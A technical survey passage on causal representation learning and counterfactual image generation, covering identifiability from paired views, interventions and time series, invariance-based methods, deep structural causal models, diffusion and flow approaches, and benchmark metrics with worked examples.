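$$x = g(z), \qquad \tilde x = g(\tilde z), \qquad \tilde z_i = z_i \ \text{ for } i \in S, \qquad \tilde z_i \sim p(z_i) \ \text{ for } i \notin S.$$

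The learner sees $x$ and $\tilde x$ but not $S$. These pairs are enough to rule out rotations of the latent space that can't be ruled out from single images. Suppose there are two standard Gaussian latents, and exactly one of them changes in each pair. If we rotate the latent space by 45 degrees, a change in $z_1$ alters both rotated coordinates, so the rotated model doesn't fit the pairs.

The theorem recovers every latent up to order and rescaling, for any smooth invertible mixing function. It assumes that a known, constant number of latents changes in each pair. It also requires that, for each latent, there is a positive probability that two randomly drawn pairs have only that latent in common among those left unchanged. This condition fails if, for example, two joints of a robot arm always change in the same pairs, because the latents left unchanged in both pairs then include both joints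 or neither.

In practice the learner must also estimate how many latents changed. The method encodes both images with a VAE and measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two encodings of each coordinate. It sets a threshold halfway between the largest and smallest divergence, and averages the two encodings of each coordinate whose divergence falls below it. With divergences of 0.1, 0.3 and 4.1, the threshold is 2.1, so the method treats the first two coordinates as shared. The decoder must then reconstruct both images from the same values of those coordinates.

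Locatello and colleagues could not prove that this threshold works for arbitrary data. But they trained more than 15,000 models on five image datasets and report that pairs were enough to learn disentangled representations reliably. They could also select good models without using the true factors, which had not been possible in the earlier study of VAEs trained on single images.

### Pairs with causally related variables

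When latents influence one another, changing a cause also changes its effects. In the two-variable example, a patient with age $z_1 = 1$ and noise $e_2 = 0.5$ has disease $z_2 = 2.5$. If the same patient were one unit older, with the same noise, the disease would be 4.5. Both latents differ between the two observations, but the noise term $z_2 - 2z_1 = 0.5$ stays the same, so a method that looks for unchanged coordinates again finds the noise and not the disease.

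Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues (2022), in *Weakly supervised causal representation learning*, show how to get from the noise to the causal variables. Let $s$ be the function that solves the structural equations, turning noise into latents, and let $\tilde s_I$ do the same after an intervention on the variables in $I$. A pair arises as follows:

$$x = g(s(e)), \qquad \tilde x = g(\tilde s_I(\tilde e)), \qquad \tilde e_i = e_i \ \text{ for } i \notin I, \qquad \tilde e_i \sim \tilde p_i \ \text{ for } i \in I.$$

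The two observations share every noise term except those of the targets. The learner sees only $x$ and $\tilde x$, not the targets.

In the two-variable example, changing age by $\Delta$ changes $x$ by $(3\Delta, 2\Delta)$, and changing the disease by $\Delta$ changes $x$ by $(\Delta, \Delta)$. The differences $\tilde x - x$ therefore lie along two directions, $(3, 2)$ and $(1, 1)$. These are the columns of the matrix that turns noise into observations, so the pairs determine both noise terms up to order and scale, even though the noise is Gaussian.

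The learner identifies the causal effect from the pairs in which the disease changed. A perfect intervention draws the new disease value $\tilde z_2$ independently of age. Under the old equation, that value would have required the noise $e_2' = \tilde z_2 - 2e_1$, which is correlated with $e_1$. The learner looks for a transformation that removes the correlation and finds $e_2' + 2e_1 = \tilde z_2$, which gives both the disease and the effect of age on it. In the pairs where age changed, the new age value is already independent of $e_2$, so there is no arrow from disease to age.

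The general theorem covers any number of real-valued latents and any smooth invertible mixing function. Every pair must involve a perfect intervention on one latent or on none, and each of these cases must have positive probability. Two models then produce the same distribution of pairs only if they have the same latents, graph and mechanisms, up to reordering and rescaling the latents.

The proof uses the fact that, with $n$ latents, a pair has $2n$ latent coordinates, but the pairs for any one target lie on an $(n+1)$-dimensional surface. The original state has $n$ free values, and the intervention adds one. Each target has its own surface, so a learner can sort the pairs by target without labels. Any other model that fits the data equally well must map these surfaces onto its own. A perfect intervention makes the target's new value independent of the old state, so that model's version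 of the value can't depend on the other latents.

This argument fails if the interventions are soft. With the drug that weakens the effect of age, pairs again lead to $z_2 - z_1$ instead of the disease. The theorem also requires each latent to be an invertible function of its noise once its parents are fixed. Brehmer and colleagues point out that, under mild conditions, any causal model can be rewritten in this form without changing its observational or interventional predictions, but the rewriting can change its counterfactuals, which pairs depend on.

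Their first implementation put an explicit causal graph inside a VAE, but training often stopped at a wrong graph. Their later version learns the function from noise to causal variables and extracts the graph afterwards. On three simulated data sets it scored 0.97 to 0.99 on a disentanglement measure whose maximum is 1. A model trained on the same pairs under the assumption of independent factors scored between 0.34 and 0.82. Both models identified the intervention correctly at least 96% of the time. The worked example suggests that both could do this because the noise terms alone are enough to show which variable changed.

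The most elaborate test used simulated images of a robot arm pressing lights, some of which could turn on other lights. The method found the correct graph, while the graph from the independent-factors model had five errors. The method worked poorly when the lights were either on or off, so their brightness had to vary continuously. In a separate test with linear causal models, accuracy fell once there were more than about ten variables.

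### Where such pairs come from

Pairs of this kind are counterfactual data; a hospital, for example, cannot observe a patient with and without dementia at the same moment. Ahuja and colleagues place the pairs at the third level of Pearl's hierarchy and note that they carry much more information than interventional distributions. Consecutive video frames come close to such pairs, but lighting drifts and objects keep moving between frames. Brehmer and colleagues leave open whether real sequences fit their model well enough, and call the setting far from practical at present. Their robot images came from a simulator, as did the photo-realistic samples in *Causal Triplet* (2023), a benchmark of before-and-after images.

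Yao, Rancati and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle*, object to calling such data "counterfactual" because both observations really occur. They add that the assumption can be much weaker than an intervention. This seems right for some pairs. For example, a hospital could scan a patient on two machines in one afternoon, and the patient's age, anatomy and disease would hardly differ between the scans.

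Software can also produce pairs, by cropping or recolouring a photograph. Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021) study this case in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*. "Content" means the latents that the alteration leaves unchanged, and "style" means those that it may change. The two can be causally related, though Brehmer and colleagues note that the graph between them has to be known. As Yao and colleagues describe the method, it trains an encoder $h$ to give both versions the same output while keeping the entropy $H$ of that output high:

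$$\min_h \ \mathbb{E}\,\big\|h(x) - h(\tilde x)\big\|^2 - H\big(h(x)\big).$$

When the encoder's outputs are confined to a fixed range, the entropy term prevents it from mapping every image to the same point. The encoder then recovers the content as a block, but there is no guarantee that it recovers the style. The alteration determines which latents count as content. For example, recolouring photographs of traffic lights would make the signal part of the style.

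### Several views of the same case

Two instruments that measure one patient at the same time also have latents in common, and nobody has to intervene. Suppose each patient has a brain scan and takes a memory test. Let $z_1$ be the contrast of the scan, $z_2$ the severity of the disease and $z_3$ the patient's education. The scan depends on $z_1$ and $z_2$, and the test on $z_2$ and $z_3$:

$$x^{(1)} = (z_1 + z_2,\; z_1 - z_2), \qquad x^{(2)} = (z_2 + z_3,\; z_3).$$

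The learner looks for a weighted sum of the scan measurements, with weights $a_1$ and $a_2$, that equals a weighted sum of the test measurements, with weights $b_1$ and $b_2$, for every patient:

$$(a_1 + a_2)\,z_1 + (a_1 - a_2)\,z_2 = b_1 z_2 + (b_1 + b_2)\,z_3.$$

If the three latents can vary separately, the terms in $z_1$ and $z_3$ must vanish. So $a_2 = -a_1$, $b_2 = -b_1$ and $b_1 = 2a_1$, and both sums are multiples of $z_2$. Setting all the weights to zero also satisfies the equation, but requiring the output to retain information rules this out.

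The same argument works for nonlinear mixing. If $h(z_1, z_2) = k(z_2, z_3)$ for every combination of values, the left side can't change with $z_3$ and the right side can't change with $z_1$, so both are functions of $z_2$ alone. The latents don't have to be independent. For example, education could protect against the disease, and the disease could affect the contrast of the scan, as long as every combination of values can still occur.

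This is a small case of the result in *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2024). Any set of views determines the block of latents that all its members share, so different sets can determine different blocks. With a third instrument that responded to $z_1$ and $z_3$, each of the three latents would be the only one shared by some pair of views, so all three could be recovered up to rescaling. If the scan and the test both also depended on age, these two views would determine only an invertible function of age and disease together.

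Latents that no two views share generally can't be recovered. In the example with two views, a model could use $z_1 + z_2$ instead of $z_1$ as the scan's unshared latent and fit the data equally well. Yao and colleagues show that unshared latents can still be recovered if they are independent of the shared ones and the encoder loses no information. In the example, the independence condition would rule out $z_1 + z_2$, because it depends on $z_2$.

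### Time sequences

In a video, even the variables that nobody touches usually change from frame to frame. A ball keeps rolling while the robot arm moves something else, so its position differs between frames but still follows the usual dynamics. *CITRIS* (Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues, 2022) uses this weaker regularity. If an action at time $t$ leaves the latents in $A$ alone, then

$$p\big(z^t_A \mid z^{t-1}, \text{action}\big) = p\big(z^t_A \mid z^{t-1}\big).$$

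Suppose two latents drift independently, and an action resets one of them. Any learned coordinate that mixes in the reset latent will generally depend on the action, even given the previous frame. The learner can therefore separate the two latents by comparing frames with and without the action.

CITRIS requires labels identifying which variables each action targeted. It also assumes that causes take at least one time step to act. A video of a switch and a lamp at one frame per second would violate this assumption, because the lamp lights up in the same frame in which somebody presses the switch. Without such instantaneous effects, the latents at time $t$ are independent of one another given the previous frame. Yao and colleagues use the same independence condition to recover the latents that change.

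Later work relaxes these assumptions one at a time. Lippe and colleagues extended their approach to instantaneous effects, where variables affect one another within a time step, but the actions must then cut these links. Their *BISCUIT* (2023) covers binary interactions, in which an action either changes a variable's dynamics or leaves them unchanged. Other methods use no actions and rely on delayed effects or on switches between regimes with different dynamics. *CaRiNG* (2024) drops the assumption that each frame determines the latent variables.

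Regimes need not switch abruptly. A car entering a bend passes gradually from one set of dynamics to another, and Fan, Zhang and Cheng (2026), in *TRACE*, treat the intermediate states as mixtures. The matrix $W(t)$ of causal effects from one time step to the next is a weighted average of $K$ fixed matrices:

$$z_t = \sigma\big(W(t)\,z_{t-1}\big) + e_t, \qquad W(t) = \sum_{k} \alpha_k(t)\,W^{(k)}, \qquad \alpha_k(t) \ge 0, \quad \sum_k \alpha_k(t) = 1.$$

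Here $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function that acts on each coordinate separately. Training uses labelled sequences from each pure regime, such as walking or running. The method first learns the latents, then estimates how far each regime shifts their expected values, and then fits the weights $\alpha_k(t)$ to a new sequence by least squares.

If the regimes differ enough, the latents are identifiable up to order and rescaling. The upper bound on the error in the weights grows with the noise and with the similarity between regimes. If the weights change smoothly, averaging over neighbouring time steps reduces the squared error at a rate of $T^{-2/3}$ for a sequence of length $T$. Having at most one more regime than latents is enough to tell the regimes apart.

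In simulations with eight latents, the recovered weights had a correlation of 0.94 with the true ones, compared with 0.72 for the best method that assumes abrupt switches. The MCC for the latents was 0.96. With a tenth of the training data, the MCC fell to 0.75, but the correlation for the weights was still 0.96 in a comparable test. A method can therefore track a change of regime without separating the latents well.

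The real-world evidence is weaker. On a 26-frame clip of a turning vehicle, TRACE reached a correlation of 0.96, compared with 0.24 for abrupt switching. The true weights for this clip are unknown, so Fan and colleagues used a proxy computed from the vehicle's velocity, which is also part of the latent state. Simply tracking the centre of the vehicle gave 0.91. They argue that errors in the proxy matter little because Pearson correlation doesn't change under monotonic transformations, but this is true only of linear ones.

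### Invariance as the common principle

Yao and colleagues argue that most of these methods follow the same procedure. The researcher chooses a property that some latents keep across a known group of observations, then trains an encoder whose output has that property without losing information about those latents. Their central theorem is that any such encoder recovers those latents as a block. If each latent has its own invariance, each block contains one latent, and the latents are recovered up to order and rescaling.

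| Data | What stays the same |
|---|---|
| Several views, or before-and-after pairs | The values of the shared latents |
| Interventions on single latents | The distribution of every latent that is not the target or downstream of it |
| Time sequences with actions | The distribution of the untouched latents given the previous time step |
| Several prediction tasks for the same input | The latents on which the tasks jointly depend |
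| One prediction task in several environments | The error of the best predictor |

According to Yao and colleagues, 30 published results are special cases of the theorem. It does not cover methods derived from nonlinear ICA with an extra observed variable, such as iVAE.

This theorem relies heavily on a separation condition, which requires the invariance to break as soon as a function depends on any latent outside the block. The condition is reasonable for invariance of exact values, as the scan and memory test showed, but can easily fail for invariance of distributions. In the two-variable example, replacing the disease with fresh noise of variance 1 leaves the distributions of both age and $z_1 - z_2$ unchanged. The variance of $z_1 - z_2$ is $1 - 4 + 5 = 2$ before the intervention and $1 + 1 = 2$ after it. An encoder that only had to produce one coordinate with a stable distribution could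 therefore return either one. If the intervention also shifted the mean of the disease, no linear combination involving the disease would keep its distribution.

A new corollary also depends on the separation condition. It states that if the causal order of the targets is known, one soft intervention per latent is enough to recover every latent up to rescaling, for any smooth invertible mixing. This appears to conflict with the finding of Zhang, Squires and colleagues that soft interventions leave latents mixed with their causes. The corollary can hold only where the separation condition excludes such mixtures, and in the two-variable example it would have to exclude them by assumption.

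To test whether recovery depends on causal meaning, Yao and colleagues invented the "nintervention". In a simulated chain $z_1 \to z_2 \to z_3$, they replaced $z_2$ with a fresh draw, while $z_3$ still depended on the old value of $z_2$. No experiment could do this, because it cuts $z_2$ off from its effects as well as its causes. The distributions of $z_1$ and $z_3$ stayed the same, and an encoder trained to preserve them recovered both variables, with an $R^2$ of 0.86 and 0.87, compared with 0.07 for $z_2$. A real intervention on $z_2$ would normally change $z_3$ too and leave only $z_1$ invariant, so the nintervention isolated more variables despite having no causal meaning.

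What, then, makes the result causal? The answer of Yao and colleagues is that causal assumptions become necessary for the graph. Three instruments can recover contrast, disease and education separately, but the learner then has ordinary observational data on three variables, which may not determine the direction of any arrow. To find the graph, one needs interventions or a restriction on the mechanisms. They give the example of post-nonlinear models, in which

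$$z_i = \gamma_i\big(m_i(\mathrm{pa}_i) + e_i\big)$$

for an invertible function $\gamma_i$. Recovery up to rescaling is good enough here, because the unknown rescaling of each latent merges into $\gamma_i$ and the learned variables still obey a model of the same form. Existing methods for observed variables can then find the graph. When only blocks are available, one can still ask how the blocks affect one another.

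Recovering the variables does not explain why they should be called causal before anyone has found a graph. Brehmer and colleagues cite the view that causal variables are the aspects of a system that one can intervene on. Their paired observations fit that view because each recovered coordinate corresponds to something that an intervention changed by itself. With several views, the choice of instruments determines which variables are recovered. If two instruments both responded only to the sum of two causes, the method would recover the sum, and no one could tell from the data that it had two parts.

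## Generating counterfactuals from known causal variables

When every scan is labelled with the patient's age, diagnosis and scanner, a model doesn't have to recover these variables from the images, so there is no uncertainty about whether a recovered variable is one cause or the sum of two. If the causal graph is also specified, the model only has to learn the mechanism of each labelled variable and the function that maps these variables to an image.

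*Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* (Melistas, Spyrou and colleagues, 2024) lists the assumptions behind most models of this kind: the causal graph is known, no unrecorded factor affects two of the variables, and every mechanism is invertible, so the values of a variable and its parents determine that variable's noise.

### The three-step computation

In the two-variable example, where $z_2 = 2z_1 + e_2$, suppose a patient has age $z_1 = 1$ and disease severity $z_2 = 2.5$. Pearl's procedure computes how severe her disease would have been at age 0 in three steps.

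1. *Abduction* infers the noise from what we observed: $e_2 = 2.5 - 2 \cdot 1 = 0.5$.
2. *Action* replaces the equation for age with $z_1 = 0$.
3. *Prediction* recomputes everything downstream of age with the old noise: $z_2 = 2 \cdot 0 + 0.5 = 0.5$.

Without the abduction step, the result would describe the population. If we set everybody's age to 0, the disease would have mean 0 and variance 1. The value 0.5 is specific to this patient, whose disease is somewhat worse than expected at her age.

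The same steps apply to the image. Suppose one pixel has brightness $x = z_1 + z_2 + e_x$, and in this patient's scan it is 3.7. Then $e_x = 3.7 - 3.5 = 0.2$, and the pixel would have been $0 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7$ at age 0. An image editor that changed her age but not her disease would return 2.7. Melistas and colleagues show the same mistake with faces: without a causal graph, editing a man into a woman can leave her with a beard, and making a bald man young can leave him bald.

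The counterfactual brightness depends on the causal graph. The reversed equation $z_1 = 0.4\,z_2 + e'$, in which disease causes age, fits labelled data on age and disease just as well. Under this graph, setting the age to 0 leaves the disease at 2.5, and the correct brightness becomes 2.7.

### Deep structural causal models

Some early models sample from interventions but do not infer the noise of a given image. In CausalGAN (Kocaoglu and colleagues, 2018), the generator follows the causal graph over the labels (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2024, *DiffusionCounterfactuals*). Suppose gender influences beards. Selecting bearded people from a data set gives almost only men, whereas intervening to give everyone a beard produces bearded men and women in the population's usual proportions. Because these faces are all newly generated, they can't show how a particular woman would look with a beard. Nasr-Esfahany,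 Alizadeh and Shah (2023), in *Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models*, count this work among methods for interventional questions.

The deep structural causal models of Pawlowski and colleagues carry out all three steps. Each labelled variable, such as age or brain volume, gets its own normalizing flow, which can be inverted exactly. The image gets a VAE, whose noise has two parts: a latent code $w$ and a residual $\varepsilon$ for each pixel. Given the code and the image's parents, the decoder outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for every pixel, and

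$$x = \mu(w, \mathrm{pa}) + \sigma(w, \mathrm{pa}) \odot \varepsilon,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. For abduction, the encoder estimates $w$ from the scan and its parents, and the residual follows as $\varepsilon = (x - \mu)/\sigma$. The model then keeps $w$ and $\varepsilon$, replaces the parents with their counterfactual values $\mathrm{pa}^*$, and applies the same equation again.

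Suppose a pixel has brightness 0.62, and the decoder gives it a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.04. The residual is 0.5. If the decoder gives a mean of 0.40 for the younger patient, with the same standard deviation, the new brightness is $0.40 + 0.04 \cdot 0.5 = 0.42$. This equals the original brightness plus the change in the decoder's mean, so fine detail survives even if the decoder can only produce blurred images. But any sign of the patient's old age that the decoder fails to capture also stays in the image.

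Pawlowski and colleagues used small VAEs with $\sigma$ close to zero on low-resolution images. De Sousa Ribeiro, Xia and colleagues (2023) argue in *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models* that such a VAE behaves almost like an invertible flow, which partly explains why images sampled from scratch looked poor. They instead use a hierarchical VAE, which builds up the image from several layers of latent codes.

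The best hierarchical VAEs learn their prior from data, and this creates a difficulty. If the prior over the codes depends on age, the codes are no longer noise, because they change when age changes. One of the paper's two designs keeps the prior independent of the labelled variables, which enter only on the way from the codes to the pixels. The other allows the dependence and treats the codes as intermediate variables through which age affects the scan. The codes must then be recomputed as well. At each layer $i$ the model works out the noise behind the code,

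$$u_i = \frac{w_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i},$$

and generates a new code from the same $u_i$ under the new age. De Sousa Ribeiro, Xia and colleagues motivate this design with the iVAE theorem.

### Diffusion and flow models

Diffusion models need a deterministic way of adding noise, or the original image would be lost. Sanchez and Tsaftaris (2022), in *Diffusion Causal Models for Counterfactual Estimation*, run such a process forwards to turn an image into its noise. They then run the denoising process from that noise, and at each step $t$ push the image $x_t$ in the direction

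$$s\,\nabla_{x_t} \log p(\mathrm{pa}^* \mid x_t),$$

where $p$ is a classifier that predicts the cause from the image and $s$ sets the strength of the push. If $s$ is too large, the result departs too far from the original. The experiments had only two variables, a class label and the image, so no change ever had to pass from one label to another. On ordinary photographs, the counterfactual was the image as it would have to change for a classifier to assign it another class. That is some way from asking what would have happened to the object in the picture.

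Zhu and colleagues guide the diffusion process with several labelled factors and learn the graph over them, as CausalVAE does. They strengthen the guidance when the image is noisier. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) infers a description of the image's content as well as its noise at every diffusion step to preserve backgrounds and individual features.

Many of the most recent models use flow matching, which trains a network $v_t$ to predict the velocity that carries a point from noise at $t = 0$ to an image at $t = 1$. Abduction follows the velocities backwards under the true parents, and prediction follows them forwards under the new ones:

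$$u = x - \int_0^1 v_t(x_t; \mathrm{pa})\,dt, \qquad x^* = u + \int_0^1 v_t(x_t; \mathrm{pa}^*)\,dt.$$

Training such a model from scratch takes more labelled scans than most hospitals have, so Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) adapt an existing generator in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*. If the generator only lacks an input for a variable such as pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), they add the input and retrain a small set of weights. If the hospital's X-rays also look different from the generator's training images, they retrain the image encoder and decoder as well. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) keeps a text-to-image model frozen and trains an added component that feeds it the causal variables.

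### Why a realistic image can be a wrong counterfactual

Two causal models can agree on every observation and every experiment, and still disagree about what would have happened to an individual. Let $X$ be a fair coin that decides whether a patient gets a drug, let $U$ be another fair coin, and let $Y = 1$ mean that the patient recovers. Consider the models

$$Y = U \qquad \text{and} \qquad Y = X \oplus U,$$

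where $X \oplus U$ ("xor") is 1 when exactly one of the two is 1. In both models half of the treated patients recover, and so do half of the untreated ones. Giving everybody the drug, or nobody, leaves the recovery rate at one half.

For an untreated patient who did not recover, $X = 0$ and $Y = 0$, so both models give $U = 0$. Had she taken the drug, she would still be ill under $Y = U$, but she would have recovered under $Y = X \oplus U$. The drug has no effect on anyone in the first model, while in the second it changes every patient's outcome, curing half and harming half. A trial in which each patient either takes the drug or doesn't can't distinguish between the two models.

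The same can happen with brain scans. Suppose the true mechanism for disease is $z_2 = 2z_1 + e_2$ above age 0.5 and $z_2 = 2z_1 - e_2$ below it. Because $e_2$ is Gaussian with mean zero, its distribution is symmetric, so the distribution of disease at each age is unchanged. For the patient with $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = 2.5$ we again infer $e_2 = 0.5$, but at age 0 her disease would have been $-0.5$ instead of $0.5$. A network trained on labelled scans could learn either mechanism, and the scans it generated would be equally realistic either way.

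Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues give conditions that make the counterfactual unique for a scalar variable. Its noise must be independent of its parents, and the variable must either strictly increase with its noise for all values of the parents or strictly decrease for all of them. The xor model fails the second condition because $Y$ increases with $U$ among untreated patients and decreases with it among treated ones, but it would satisfy a weaker condition that allowed the direction to vary.

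Under these conditions, a patient keeps her rank. With $e_2 = 0.5$, she is at the 69th percentile of disease severity for her age, so she would also have been at the 69th percentile at age 0. That percentile corresponds to a severity of 0.5, which matches the result of the three-step computation. Equations with additive noise, equations in which the parents also scale the noise by a positive factor, and post-nonlinear models all meet the condition automatically.

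For invertible mechanisms in general, *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned Structural Causal Models* (2023) requires that all models that fit the data recover the same noise up to a single invertible recoding. The age-dependent mechanism violates this requirement because its recoding is $e_2 \to e_2$ above age 0.5 and $e_2 \to -e_2$ below. *Counterfactual identifiability beyond global monotonicity* (2026) studies what must replace the assumption of a fixed direction.

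Ordinary data cannot confirm that the direction is fixed, since the rival mechanism fits equally well, so the assumption has to come from subject knowledge. It seems reasonable for the effect of age on brain volume, but much less so for a drug that helps some patients and harms others.

The theorem no longer applies without further data when there is hidden confounding, meaning that an unrecorded factor affects both a cause and its effect. Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues restore uniqueness with an instrument, a variable that is independent of the noise and affects the outcome only through the cause. The instrument must influence the cause strongly and take at least as many values as the cause, and the fixed direction is still necessary. Uniqueness also holds for any invertible mechanism, even when the outcome has many dimensions, if recorded variables account for all of the dependence between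 the cause and the noise (the "backdoor" condition) and shift the noise distribution enough.

### Extending uniqueness to images

"Increasing" has no obvious meaning for the noise that generates a whole image. Rotating Gaussian noise by an angle that depends on the patient's age doesn't change the distribution of scans at each age, but it may make a patient's counterfactual scan show someone else's anatomy.

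De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker (2025), in *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport*, exclude such rotations by restricting the mechanism. Many functions turn a given noise distribution into the distribution of scans at a given age. They select the one that moves the noise by the smallest average squared distance. Under regularity conditions on the densities there is exactly one such function $T$, and it satisfies

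$$\langle T(u) - T(u'),\, u - u' \rangle \ge 0$$

for any two noise vectors, which generalises the idea of an increasing function.

This guarantees a unique answer, but that answer is correct only if the real mechanism also has this form. There is no obvious reason why anatomy should minimise squared distances between noise and pixels. The answer also depends on the noise distribution, which the theorem fixes as uniform.

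The paper also claims that the map from factual to counterfactual images satisfies the same inequality, so that patients keep their relative order. This doesn't follow in more than one dimension. Suppose two-pixel images arise as $(u_1,\, u_2/10)$ at one age and as $(2u_1 + u_2,\, u_1 + u_2)$ at another. Both functions are of the least-distance kind. Two patients whose images differ by $(2, -1)$ at the first age have noise that differs by $(2, -10)$, so their counterfactual images at the second age differ by $(-6, -8)$. The inner product of the two image differences is $-12 + 8 = -4$, and the patient whose first pixel was brighter at the first age has the darker first pixel at the second.

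In practice, De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker approximate the least-distance function by matching noise vectors to images within each training batch. Matching across all ages would give older patients systematically different noise, which would violate the assumption that noise is independent of age. They therefore match only within groups of images that have the same values for their causal parents, such as age.

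One test of the method used ellipses, where the correct counterfactuals are known. The noise consists of an ellipse's two half-axes, the parent is an angle, and the "image" is the point on the ellipse at that angle. Given one point, the model must predict the points at all other angles. When the noise was independent of the angle, an earlier invertible model by Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues had an average error of 607%, while the new method's was 0.76%. A flow without the special matching had an error of 2.3% with 50 computation steps, so most of the improvement came from flow matching itself. The special matching mattered far more with two steps, where the error was 1.06% with it and 33.6% without it.

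### Measures that stand in for the true counterfactual

Researchers rarely have the true counterfactual image, so they score properties that it should have. Melistas and colleagues use four.

*Composition* tests whether the model returns the original image when no variable is changed. The model infers the noise and regenerates the image with the same parents, once or several times, and the score is the distance from the original. For complex images they prefer LPIPS, a distance computed from the features of a trained vision network, to a pixel-by-pixel comparison.

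*Effectiveness* measures whether the requested change happened. A separate network, trained on real images, predicts the attribute from the counterfactual image, and the score is how well this prediction matches the requested value.

*Minimality* checks that the rest of the image changed no more than necessary. The measure, from Sanchez and Tsaftaris, gives a better score to an image that has moved away from its old class but is closer to the original image than real images of the new class are.

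*Realism* is how closely the generated images, as a set, resemble real ones. The usual measure is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), a distance between the distributions of the two sets' neural network features.

Other papers add *reversibility*, which means that changing a patient's age and then changing it back should restore the scan. Melistas and colleagues leave it out because some interventions can't be undone.

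A wrong model can do well on all of these. The mechanism that flips the noise at age 0.5 reproduces every patient exactly when nothing changes, produces the requested age, and takes the patient with disease 2.5 to $-0.5$ at age 0 and back to 2.5. Its scans have the right distribution at every age. On minimality, 0.5 would score better than $-0.5$ because it is the smaller change, but the smaller change isn't necessarily the true one. In the drug example, the model in which the drug does nothing would always score best on minimality.

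Effectiveness can also fail to detect a wrong causal graph, because it compares the image with attributes that the assumed graph produced. Vishnubhatla, Ma and colleagues (2026) prove a related result for the image step in *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference*, showing that no measure based on attributes can distinguish two methods that both produce the requested attributes exactly.

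Most researchers who use these measures acknowledge their limits. De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker warn that good scores are not evidence of causal validity. *Causal-Adapter* reports that its edits are largely reversible but notes that this gives no formal guarantee. The problem also affects later uses of the images. In *Counterfactual Marginalisation*, Ibrahim, Warr and colleagues (2026) test X-ray classifiers on generated counterfactuals and note that their metrics depend on the generator's realism and causal validity.

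### The 2024 benchmark

Melistas and colleagues compared a VAE, a hierarchical VAE and a GAN, using normalizing flows for the labelled variables in every case. They tested the models on handwritten digits with adjustable thickness and brightness, celebrity photographs from the CelebA data set, and brain MRI scans from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative. The face experiment had two versions, one with two unrelated attributes and one with four, in which age and gender influence beards and baldness.

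| Test | VAE | Hierarchical VAE | GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composition, brain scans (LPIPS, lower is better) | 0.306 | 0.101 | 0.268 |
| Effectiveness, changing a digit (accuracy, higher is better) | 0.775 | 0.972 | 0.451 |
| Effectiveness, changing age in faces with four attributes (F1, higher is better) | 0.35 | 0.654 | 0.413 |
| Effectiveness, changing ventricular volume (error, lower is better) | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
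| Realism, faces with four attributes (FID, lower is better) | 59.4 | 35.7 | 27.9 |
| Minimality, brain scans (lower is better) | 0.352 | 0.347 | 0.353 |

The hierarchical VAE did best on most tests. The GAN's faces were the most realistic in the four-attribute version, but the person or background had often changed. On brain scans, the models hardly differ in minimality scores but differ clearly on the other measures. The hierarchical VAE did worse than the VAE at moving a brain image to a different slice, scoring 0.41 against 0.46.

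The hierarchical VAE's lead on faces should be treated with some caution. Its counterfactuals at first did not reflect the requested attributes, so Melistas and colleagues trained it further with classifiers that checked its counterfactuals. Effectiveness is also measured with classifiers, so this training probably improved the model's effectiveness score in particular. The method also failed on faces at 256 by 256 pixels, four times the width used in the benchmark. Attempts to extend the diffusion model of Sanchez and Tsaftaris to larger causal graphs also failed.

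### Results since the benchmark

Flow models have since improved on the hierarchical VAE in several respects. De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker compared the two on chest X-rays labelled with sex, race, age and disease. They measured the gap between a classifier's AUC (its ability to rank positive cases above negative ones) on counterfactual images and on real images. With randomly chosen interventions, the gap for race fell from 12.5 percentage points with the VAE to 0.7 with the flow. The gap for disease was about the same for both models (0.59 and 0.64 points), but when the intervention was on disease, it fell from 3.8 to 2.3. The extra error in age rose slightly, from 0.3 to 0.5 years. On disease interventions, the flow with the least-distance matching did worse than an ordinary flow, which they attribute to either a poor approximation or hidden confounding.

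Xing and colleagues moved the flow from pixels into the compressed latent space of a VAE, which allows higher resolution. When they changed the direction from which an X-ray was taken, a classifier still recognised the patient's original sex in 94.8% of cases, compared with 73.4% for a hierarchical VAE. For effusion the figure was 72.6%, compared with 76.2% for a flow that works on pixels. Detail that the encoder discards cannot be recovered, so the method loses the uniqueness guarantee for the image and some accuracy in composition and reversibility.

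Vishnubhatla and colleagues asked whether abduction for the image is worthwhile when a pretrained model does it. Running such a model backwards returns a noise vector, but this isn't guaranteed to be the noise of the true mechanism. They compared abduction with a method that changes the image directly, without computing the noise, by adding up the differences between the velocities for the new attributes and those for the old ones. If the attributes stay the same, the differences are zero and the image is unchanged.

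They used both methods on brain scans from 91 people to enlarge the ventricles to the 95th percentile.

| Brain scans | With noise inference | Without noise inference |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the requested change delivered | 82.1% | 46.8% |
| Distance from the original after changing and restoring the volume (LPIPS) | 0.43 | 0.05 |
| Unstable outputs | 15 of 273 | 0 of 273 |

Inferring the noise produced more of the intended change but preserved the patient less well. Results on faces were similar with a frozen text-to-image model, Stable Diffusion 3. The method without noise inference kept faces closer to the original but almost completely failed to produce baldness, with an F1 of 0.04 compared with 0.41 when the noise was inferred. With a smaller model trained from scratch, however, the method without noise inference was more effective on all four attributes for the same amount of compute.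 The trade-off therefore depends on the model as well as the method.

The same experiment included a baseline that ignored the original photograph and generated a random face with the requested attributes. Its effectiveness score for age was 0.57, higher than the 0.54 for noise inference with the most computing steps, so a face can score well on effectiveness without resembling the person in the original photograph. The model trained from scratch also produced similar faces for many different photographs, and Vishnubhatla and colleagues point out that neither effectiveness nor distance from the original detects this failure.

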